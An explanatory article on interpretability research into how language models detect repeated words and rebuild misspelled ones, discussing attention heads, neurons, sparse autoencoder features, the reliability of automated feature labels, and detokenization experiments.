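# How language models detect and continue repeated words, and how they read misspelled ones

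## Repeated words, garbled words and the parts of a model that process them

Given a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To generate text, a program picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A passage that repeats itself is easier to continue, because the earlier occurrence shows what is likely to come next. A model's own output can also settle into a loop, repeating the same sentence or answer, sometimes until a length limit stops it. Misspelled words may never have occurred in the model's training text, yet the model often correctly continues a passage that contains them.

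Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, have linked particular components of language models to repeated words and misspelled ones. Some components are more active when a word appears a second time, and others when a word contains a wrong letter. A few make a model repeat itself when a researcher artificially increases their activity. Following this work requires some knowledge of what the components are and what evidence is needed to show that one of them has a given effect.

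### Four kinds of input

The simplest input is one word repeated several times in a row. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used prompts like "He hit Jack Jack Jack", but with more repetitions of the name, and compared a model's preference for another "Jack" with its preference for "Jackson". Phrases and whole paragraphs can also be repeated. Some of the paper's test texts repeat short groups of words, and others contain an entire answer written out five times.

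A misspelled text need not repeat anything. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word defined. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most for the answer. For example, "a young swan", the definition of "cygnet", became "a youneg s5wan".

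Disfluent text, such as "I I was, um, the the", contains the stutters, false starts, fillers and accidentally doubled words found in a faithful transcript of speech. It overlaps with plain repetition, since "the the" repeats a word immediately, but here the repeat is a slip that a careful editor would remove.

Many repetitions are correct. A biography repeats its subject's name on every page, a list of addresses repeats the town, and program code has to repeat variable names and brackets. Even a word repeated immediately can be correct, as in "She had had enough." A filter that deleted every doubled word would damage good sentences, and a model that avoided all repetition could not write a working program. To predict well, a model has to register both that something has occurred before and whether it should occur again, and different components may carry those two pieces of information.

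### Tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, for each token. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits unusual strings into several.

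For this reason, one wrong letter changes the input by more than one letter. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". The model receives the vectors for "neg" and the common pronoun "you" instead of the vector for "young", and every later word shifts by one position. The token numbers don't show that the misspelled word was one letter away from "young".

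A misspelling usually both changes a word's letters and splits the word into more pieces, but these are separate disturbances. Even the correctly spelled "young" can go into the model as "y" and "oung". Tsuji and colleagues used such split but correct words as a control. If a component responds as much to "y" and "oung" as to "you" and "neg" (from the misspelling "youneg"), it is responding to the split and may have nothing to do with spelling.

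Tokenization also affects repeated words, because many tokenizers assign different tokens to a word with a space before it and the same word without one. Two occurrences that look identical in print can therefore enter the model as different numbers.

### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the description of them that most of the work on repetition uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. A layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

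h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feed-forward)

where h is the residual stream at one position and the two Δ terms are what the layer's two halves contribute. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless another layer cancels it.

The attention half of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, transforms the result and adds it to the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position i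 is

Σ_(j≤i) a_ij x_j W_OV

with a_ij the weight on position j, x_j the vector found there, and W_OV a learned matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. A separate learned matrix determines the weights, so where a head takes information from and what it takes are two distinct things to investigate. A duplicate-token head, for instance, puts its weight on the earlier occurrence of the current token, while an induction head puts it on whatever followed that occurrence and makes the same continuation more likely.

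The feed-forward half works on each position alone. It contains thousands of neurons, and a neuron here is one output of the layer's activation function. Leaving out refinements, neuron u compares the residual stream x with a learned input pattern and produces an activation

n_u = g(x · w_in,u)

where g is the activation function. The layer then adds n_u times a second learned vector, w_out,u, to the stream. The input pattern fixes when the neuron is active, and the output vector fixes what its activity changes.

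*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention heads read the current and all preceding positions, while feed-forward layers process each position independently. So no neuron can compare the third "Jack" with the second by itself. If a neuron is more active on repeated words, some attention head in the same layer or an earlier one must already have brought evidence of the earlier occurrence to that position. Likewise, the vector for "neg" contains nothing about the preceding "you" until a head moves that information there. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Such a model would make the same prediction after every "Jack" in the row. Finding a neuron that responds to repetition therefore doesn't show where in the network the match takes place.

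After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a prediction. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

Here h_L is the residual stream after the last layer L, and LN is the normalisation. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also split a score into the contributions of different components. Yao and colleagues used this to estimate how much each layer raised the score for "Jack" relative to "Jackson".

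### Features and sparse autoencoders

A few neurons in a language model represent nearly one thing each, but most are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity is also a problem in attention heads, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers.

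The leading explanation is superposition. A text can have far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons, but only a few of them apply at a time. A network can therefore represent each property as its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons that interpretability researchers call a feature. These directions interfere with each other somewhat, but the network can tolerate this because they seldom matter at the same time. On this hypothesis, each neuron takes part in many features, so its activity looks jumbled.

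Bricken and colleagues found that superposition is not the only cause. They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and a text in which one of four equally common properties, A to D, always determines the next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to both A and B.

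A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features from the jumble. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

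x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) W_dec,i

In this sum, W_dec,i is the direction of feature i and f_i(x) is its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for using many features at once, so nearly all the activations are zero on a given token. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which changes little in practice. They applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Ideally, the third "Jack" in a row activates one feature for first names, another for repeated words and few others.

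The dictionary also gives researchers a handle on the model. To steer with feature i, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs:

X̂ = X + λ W_dec,i

X is the original activations, and λ is the strength of the change made to them. A positive λ amplifies the feature, and a negative λ suppresses it. The later layers then compute with X̂ as if the earlier layers had produced it.

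SAEs do not capture everything a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. An SAE could therefore miss a mechanism for handling repeats. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an SAE may also split one concept into several features or merge related concepts. A feature labelled "doubled words" could therefore represent only part of a broader concept. The training text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. An SAE trained only on edited prose might likewise have no feature for stutters.

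### Responding to repetition, causing it, and doing only that

A claim to have found "the repetition neuron" in a model can mean that the neuron responds to repetition, that it causes repetition, or that it does nothing else. Each of these needs its own evidence, and evidence for the first is by far the easiest to get.

To show that a component responds to repetition, researchers record its activation on repetitive text and on matched text without the repeats, and subtract one average from the other. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of text using the model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe establishes only a correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Repeated text is also easier to predict than other text, so a component that only tracks predictability would produce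 the same result.

To show that part of a model causes a behavior, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running, usually by setting the component's output to zero, though some researchers substitute its average output or its output on a different text. If a model stops repeating itself when a neuron is ablated, the neuron was necessary for the repetition in those texts. Steering can instead amplify a feature, and if the model then repeats itself where it otherwise would not, the feature is sufficient to cause repetition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that such results hold only for a specified distribution of inputs, so a neuron that matters for repeated names may be irrelevant to repeated code.

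Both interventions can mislead. Later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero in training, in which case the damage is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair, so an important component can look dispensable. Amplification can make a component's effect look larger than it is unless there is a control for comparison. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) forced the neurons they had identified to be active, and the models repeated themselves more often than when randomly chosen neurons were activated. But activating the random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, perhaps because any large disturbance can push a model into a loop.

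A feature that causes repetition does not necessarily respond to it, either. Yao and colleagues found features that made models repeat themselves when amplified. The recurring ones were related to names, times and mathematics.

The claim that a component does only one job is the hardest to support, because it requires tests on text where the component should have no effect. Tsuji and colleagues ran such a test for misspelling. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they set to zero the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typing errors. Accuracy on definitions with one misspelled word fell from 0.86 to 0.73, whereas silencing the same number of random neurons left it at 0.87. This is fair evidence that the chosen neurons help the model cope with errors. The researchers had selected definitions that the intact model answered correctly when every word was spelled correctly,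 so accuracy on the correctly spelled versions started at 1.00. It fell to 0.84 without the chosen neurons and to 0.98 without the random ones. The loss on correctly spelled text was slightly larger than the loss on misspelled text, so the chosen neurons contribute at least as much to reading correctly spelled words as to reading misspelled ones.

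## How such features are found and how their labels are tested

Researchers have two main ways to find neurons or features that respond to repetition or misspelling. The first is to score components on two contrasting kinds of text. Tsuji and colleagues, for example, scored every neuron in Gemma 2 2B by how much more active it was on misspelled words than on correct ones, then used the scores to decide which neurons to silence. The second starts from a feature whose meaning is unknown. A program collects the texts on which the feature is most active, and a language model writes a label for what those texts have in common. Researchers can also amplify features to see which ones make a model repeat itself, but a feature found this way still needs a label.

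### Contrast scores

For repetition, Hiraoka and Inui worked with the models' own output in *Repetition Neurons*. They had each model generate texts and kept 1,000 in which the same ten tokens appeared three times, at equal intervals, within a span of 100 tokens. They defined the onset of repetition as the point where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. The score of neuron n is then

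Δ_n = ā_n − a_n

where ā_n is the neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens from the onset onwards, and a_n is its average over the 30 tokens before the onset. Both averages cover all 1,000 texts. To take invented numbers, a neuron with an average of 0.2 before the onset and 0.9 after it has a score of 0.7.

For misspelling, Tsuji and colleagues compared the clean and typo versions of each definition with the split control, in which the words are correct but cut into pieces. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of the affected word and the answer, and then over all the definitions. This gives one number s_n for each version, and the score is

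Δ_n = s_n(typo) − max(s_n(clean), s_n(split))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neuron averages 0.9 on the typo version, 0.2 on the clean version and 0.8 on the split version. The neuron responds mostly to a word being split, so its score is only 0.1. Without the split version, it would have scored 0.7 and looked like a typo neuron.

Both teams classed the highest-scoring neurons, usually the top 0.5%, as repetition neurons or typo neurons. In Gemma-2B, which has 294,912 neurons, that is about 1,475. This method would select neurons even in a model with no specialised ones, and some neurons will score well by chance, so both teams tested their neurons on new material. Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 further texts for each model. Tsuji and colleagues chose neurons using 100 definitions and used the other 4,900 to measure the effect of ablating them.

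The repetition score has no equivalent of the split version. It compares earlier and later parts of the same text, so any other difference between them also affects the score.

### Labels written by a language model

A contrast score can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of unnamed features, too many for people to label by reading examples of each. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. To score an explanation, they had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, then compared the predictions with the real values.

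OpenAI, where the team worked, called the explanations imperfect when it released them. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the scores were generally quite low, and even lower for neurons in deeper layers. The team also calculated a second score on a mix of top texts and random ones. The random texts help expose explanations that fit every top text but are far too broad. For example, "nouns" would fit all the top texts of a neuron that responds only to the names of rivers.

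The method spread because it is cheap. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. It also found that the models' explanations resembled those written by people.

Most public labels are on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature. Its labelling methods have a language model write the labels, and they differ in what they give that model. The *np_max-act* method supplies the token on which the feature was most active in each text, with a window of 24 tokens around it. The *np_acts-logits-general* method uses the same window and adds the ten tokens whose scores the feature raises most. Neither method's description mentions repetition, but the window can leave out the earlier occurrence of a repeated phrase. If the phrase first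 occurred 200 tokens earlier, the window contains only the second occurrence, so the labelling model has no evidence of the repetition and will probably describe the phrase itself.

Many features also relate more to the next token than to the current one. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". In all the texts that activated it most strongly, the next token was an 8. A newer method, which lists the tokens that come next, labelled the feature "say 8". Lin expected the newer method to be weaker on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, which include repetition over a distance, though he had not yet found an example of this weakness.

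Different language models can also give the same feature different labels. Neuronpedia's examples for *oai_token-act-pair*, the older method, include one feature with three labels. GPT-4o mini connected it with economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4 Turbo with locations or proper nouns, and GPT-4o with names of places. The text shown with all three labels comes from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, and none of the labels fits it well.

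### Features labelled for repetition

A feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has the label "repeated phrases" on Neuronpedia. A second label, written by another language model, describes it as responding to "words repeated many times in succession". The feature is active on 0.011% of tokens. A feature from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B has a similar-sounding label on Neuronpedia, 'instances of the word "repeat" and its variations', but this label describes particular words, not repeated text. If both labels are right, "Please repeat the question" should activate only the Gemma feature, and "Jack Jack Jack" only the Llama feature.

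Each page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which allows a rough check of the label. For the Gemma feature these are "repeat", "repeats", "repeating", "repetition" and other forms of the word, so the label fits. For the Llama feature the list begins with ".cc", "ky", "cross" and "ulta", which have nothing visible in common. The right continuation of a repeated phrase depends on the phrase, so a feature for repetition would have no fixed set of words to promote. The Llama list is therefore not evidence for or against the label, which only the feature's activity on suitable texts can confirm.

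Several other features whose labels mention repetition concern words about repetition. One in GPT-2 Small, which Neuronpedia labels "phrases related to repeated actions or events", promotes "repeats", "repetition" and "offenders", as in "repeat offenders". Another in the same model is labeled as responding to the word "repeat". Neuronpedia lists "lling", "lled" and "aters" among the tokens it promotes, and these are the endings of "repelling", "repelled" and "repeaters", so it more likely responds to the fragment "repe". A feature from Gemma 2 27B is labeled "stuttering and tic disorders" on Neuronpedia, and its second label describes tokens that name or describe stuttering and hesitation, so neither gives reason to expect the feature to be active on disfluent text such as "I I was, um".

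Labels can also be so broad that they are hard to disprove. Neuronpedia lists a Llama feature labelled "repeated mentions of key phrases or concepts within a text" and one from the older Gemma-2B that is described as responding wherever a word or phrase occurs several times in a document. Almost any long document fits both descriptions. The two features are active about 44 times as often as the one labelled "repeated phrases". The Gemma feature also promotes the beginnings of unrelated words, such as "maneu" and "accla".

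A feature from layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "repeated patterns or sequences of letters in words" on Neuronpedia, but it promotes "lings", "iness" and "ings". A plainer label would be "word endings". The labelling model may have confused an ending shared across examples with repetition within each text. This is a guess, but the same error could occur with almost any feature, because its top-activating texts resemble one another.

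Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for the label 'repeated phrases or the use of "in"' has a long list of examples to check the label against. Many are short questions to a chat model, followed by the beginning of an answer that restates the question. For instance, the answer to "What is a debit card?" starts "A debit card is often used". The first half of the label fits these examples. However, some of the top examples, including one asking what a funambulist walks on, end before the answer begins and contain no repetition. "Short question to a chatbot" would fit more of the top examples than "repeated phrases" does. Weaker examples include requests for Python programs, which may be where "the use of 'in'" came from.

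Labels for misspelling features are no more dependable. A feature in Gemma 2 27B has two labels on Neuronpedia, "misspelled words and corrections" and a description of markup in angle brackets. The tokens it promotes include "sic", "spelled" and "misspelled", which favors the first label. Another feature on Neuronpedia has one label that refers to misspelled variations of "somewhat" and a second that mentions only the word and related variations. None of that feature's top promoted tokens is related to spelling.

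### Topic, position and predictability

A feature can be most active on repetitive text without responding to repetition. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens, whereas an SAE should ideally use each feature rarely. To test whether these frequently active features are just by-products of training, they removed the directions these features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. It learned almost no frequently active features. When they removed an equal number of ordinary features instead, the new SAE did learn frequently active ones. The model's activations therefore do contain properties that apply to a large share of tokens, and the researchers identified several. Three could easily be mistaken for repetition, although Sun and colleagues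 do not discuss that possibility.

Some features follow the current topic. They come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and the active member often switches when the subject changes. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model with each member of this pair and asked a language model to judge which of the two subjects the output was closer to. The judge found the answer unclear in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71.1% when they came from other texts. The pair seems to mark whichever subject is active and to have no fixed meaning. Words recur while a text stays on one subject, so a labelling model could describe such a feature as "repeated mentions of key concepts".

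Other features track position in the text. Sun and colleagues counted a feature as positional if its activity had a rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Earlier researchers had found similar neurons. Such a neuron could get a high repetition score because the 30 tokens after the onset always come later than the 30 before it. If its activation rose by 0.01 with every token, it would score 0.3 without responding to repetition, since the two windows are 30 tokens apart on average. Measuring the difference between the same two windows in texts that never repeat, and subtracting it from the score, would remove the error.

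Predictability is harder to separate from repetition. In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found a pair of features whose activity correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Ablating one of the two changed the entropy far more than ablating any of 50 randomly chosen features. Entropy normally falls when a text starts to repeat, so a feature that is more active at low entropy would become more active at that point. It would also become more active in the middle of the alphabet, where the next letter is predictable without any repetition.

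### Feature absorption

Features can also fail to activate on text that fits their label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect tokens beginning with S. Its F1 score is a fairly good 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Yet it is inactive on "short", which the model can spell easily.

A different feature is active on "short", one specific to that word in its various forms. Its direction includes a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as in the general feature. But it is about five times as active on that token, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information to the residual stream. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature first, ablating it had no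 significant effect. They use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific feature supplies information that a general one normally would, and the general one is inactive in exactly those cases.

The cause is the penalty on using many features at once. Let d₀ be the direction for "starts with S" and d₁ the direction for "short", each of length one and at right angles to the other. With two separate features, the SAE rebuilds d₀ + d₁ using two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along d₀ + d₁, also scaled to length one, rebuilds it just as exactly with an activation of √2, about 1.4, so the penalty is smaller. The SAE can reduce the penalty this way whenever one property implies another, as "short" implies an initial S.

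Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE of the same size. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's general feature stopped responding when both occurred. They then tested hundreds of SAEs on a real language model and found absorption in every one. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released SAEs trained with a newer technique, Matryoshka training, which it says fixes certain flaws in the earlier set.

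The experiments concern first letters, but absorption could also affect features for repetition, because every repeated name is also a repeated word. An SAE could learn a general feature for repeated words that is inactive on repeated names because a feature for repeated names has absorbed it. A researcher who saw the general feature inactive on "Jack Jack Jack" might then wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the repeat. A researcher who ablated only that feature would also underestimate how much the model depends on information about repetition. To find the absorbed information, a researcher could train a probe to detect repetition and look for other features that contain the probe's direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

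### Testing a label

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour. It recommends testing the label on texts that weren't used to write it, including hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples but lack the property in question. It also recommends checking whether the label fits unrelated features equally well. When a label links a neuron to a concept, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes the claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept, and no others, from the claim that the concept affects the model's behaviour through the neuron.

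*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a good example of how to test the first claim. Two language models each write one-sentence labels and test the other's. The labelling model reads up to ten of the examples that activate a feature most strongly and five from each quarter of its range of activity, so the label does not depend on the extremes alone. The testing model receives the label and texts from a separate set of articles, and predicts whether each text activates the feature. These texts are up to 50 that activate it, 50 random ones that do not, and up to 50 hard negatives, which do not activate it but do activate a feature with a similar direction. The score is the probability that the testing model ranks an activating text above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a label like "repeated phrases", good hard negatives would be texts that discuss repetition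 but contain no repeated phrases.

Other recent work suggests which labels to doubt. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that methods that write a label in a single pass work poorly for neurons that respond to several concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start (stable features) with features that do not (unstable features). Labels predicted the activity of stable features better. Among labels that scored well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. A feature for word endings is thus more likely than a feature for phrases to be an accident of one training run, although recurrence does not show that a label is correct.

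Strict grading can lead graders to reject genuine repetition features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs graders to reject vague labels, such as "important words", and labels that give only the topic of a sentence. It also requires the evidence for a label to be close to the most active token. That is sensible for most features, but the evidence that a word is a repeat is wherever the word first occurred, which may be far from that token.

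An SAE may not be the best detector of a property when a researcher can write texts with and without it. *AxBench*, a benchmark on two Gemma models, found that simple statistical methods detected concepts better than SAE features. Repetition is easy to add or remove, so contrast scores suit it, provided that the two sets of texts differ in nothing else. Hiraoka and Inui used the models' own loops, in which position and predictability change along with repetition. Artificial texts can separate these three. The tests in the table are inferences from the problems with topic, position and predictability, not a procedure from any one paper.

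| Text | Expected activity if the component responds to repeated wording | Other explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, then the same tokens in the same order | High in the second copy only | Topic |
| Random tokens of the same total length, with no repeated sequence | Low throughout | Position late in the text |
| A repeated passage with all its words shuffled | Lower than before shuffling | Topic or vocabulary |
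| A passage followed by a paraphrase in new words | Low in the paraphrase | Repeated meaning |
| The alphabet, written once | Low throughout | Predictability |
| A discussion of repetition that repeats no phrase | Low throughout | Words such as "repeat" |

Shuffling destroys repeated phrases, but individual words still occur more than once. A component that stays active on shuffled text may therefore be responding to the topic or to any recurring word. Testing it on the random tokens can show which.

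Randomly chosen neurons are a weak control for ablation. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so setting random ones to zero may change very little. A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers with similar average activity. Ablating these would disturb the model about as much as ablating the neurons being tested, so any difference in how often the model repeated itself would be better evidence that the tested neurons have a particular role in repetition.

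## How a misspelled word is rebuilt from its pieces

Meta's Llama 2 7B has a token for "development". If a writer leaves out the "p", the model receives three tokens, "de", "vel" and "oment", and has to recover the intended word from them. Researchers call this process detokenization. Attention heads in the early layers bring information about "de" and "vel" to the position of "oment", the only one of the three positions with access to the whole word. Feed-forward layers then turn the vector there into something close to the vector for "development", and later layers use the result much as they would the correctly spelled word. Most of the evidence comes from correctly spelled words that researchers cut into pieces. Misspelled words seem to go through the same steps, but with less success.

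### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, altered words from Wikipedia text that were each a single token. They split some into two to five random pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and put a typing error in others by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. The model read each altered word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text.

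After every layer, Kaplan and colleagues compared the residual stream at the word's last piece with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted the word as recovered if the closest vector belonged to the original word. This is a variant of the logit lens, which usually applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate vectors to see which next token they make most likely. The researchers used the input vectors instead because they wanted to identify the current word.

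In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, recovery began after the first few layers and peaked around layer 15. At the peak, the model had recovered more than 80% of the cut words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. These figures rise to 93.2% and 66% if a word counts as recovered when it appears at any layer. Both kinds of word reach the model in pieces, so most of the difference probably comes from the wrong letters. A word that fails this test may still be present in a form that doesn't resemble its input vector.

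Many rarer words have no token of their own, so they have no input vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt in which the model had to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. The researchers concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" with more words than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

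They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish real words from nonsense made of shuffled word pieces. It was right 89% of the time using the vector at the last piece, and 61% using the vector at the piece before. The model therefore seems to assemble the word at its last piece rather than gradually across all of them.

### How attention gathers the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 words that were each split into two pieces. They found that in the model's second and third layers, the second piece put unusually high attention on the first. From the fourth layer until about the middle of the network, it put less attention on the first piece than an ordinary word puts on the word before it. This timing fits the account, but attention weights alone don't show what information a head moves or whether the model depends on it.

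Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this by activation patching, which means copying a component's output from a run on one text into a run on another. They paired words that share their last piece. For example, Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Any difference at the position of the shared piece must come from what attention brings from the first piece. Across 6,409 such pairs, they copied the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a full rebuild of the successful run's word.

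The researchers then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward half closed 53%. So attention supplies information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward half combines it with the last one. As a control, they copied attention outputs between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

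Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. Two-piece words were mostly complete by the third layer and six-piece words by the seventh. The middle pieces relayed information from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position in the text needed five to ten layers, while those with the rotary position encoding used in Llama needed one to five.

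Only a few heads do most of this rebuilding. In Llama 2 7B, three heads in the second layer together closed 39% of the gap. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) looked for such heads in GPT-2 by calculating which tokens each head would attend to from the weights alone, without running the model. To rebuild "sapiens", for example, a head must attend from "iens" to "sap". One of the twelve heads in the first layer gives identical tokens the highest scores, so it would attend most to an earlier "iens" and is unlikely to join pieces of words.

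*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, an exploratory blog post from its author's first interpretability project, describes a head of this kind in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. When asked what "comptuer" means, the intact model answered that it means a computer. With head 3 of the first layer set to zero, it answered that the word is a verb meaning "to be a part of something". The author calls this a subword-merging head because it moves information between pieces of the same word, whether or not the word is misspelled.

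The author then ablated each head in turn on a set of misspelled words that the intact model could correct. The score was the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the first piece of the misspelled one. Only ablating the merging head changed the score much. All the words in this test had their first two letters swapped, and the author warns that the result might not extend to other errors and that backup heads could have hidden the importance of some heads. It is also unclear what the merging head copies, because its output seldom decoded to the preceding piece but often decoded to tokens beginning with that piece's last letter.

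### From pieces to a word

Researchers disagree about what the feed-forward layers do with the gathered pieces. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the layers retrieve a stored word. When they applied their test to the feed-forward outputs for misspelled words, they found the intended word in at least one layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

The researchers then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and set to zero the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. A large drop was likely, though, because the researchers had chosen those outputs for their resemblance to the whole word.

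A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can still answer a question. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. The intact model answered 88% correctly. Removing random feed-forward outputs reduced accuracy to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently needs those outputs to use the name, whatever computation produces them.

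Busigin and Pinter reject the view that the model retrieves a stored entry for the word. They multiplied the second layer's feed-forward output by a factor that rose from zero to one, and the similarity between the split word and the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that retrieval would produce a sudden step. The smooth rise is weak evidence against retrieval, because any lookup inside the layer would have happened before its output was scaled, and adding a retrieved vector at half strength would also give a partial result.

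### Whether later layers need the rebuilt word

A word could appear in the residual stream without affecting the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested this with questions split into single letters. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any letter, a looser criterion than Kaplan's. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and the set of questions.

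The researchers then removed the recovered word from the residual stream at each of its letters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here h is the residual stream, w is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix, and ⟨h, w⟩ is their dot product. Doing this from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy substantially. Starting in a later layer hardly changed it, presumably because the model had already used the word by then. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers also reduced recovery, which agrees with the patching results for attention.

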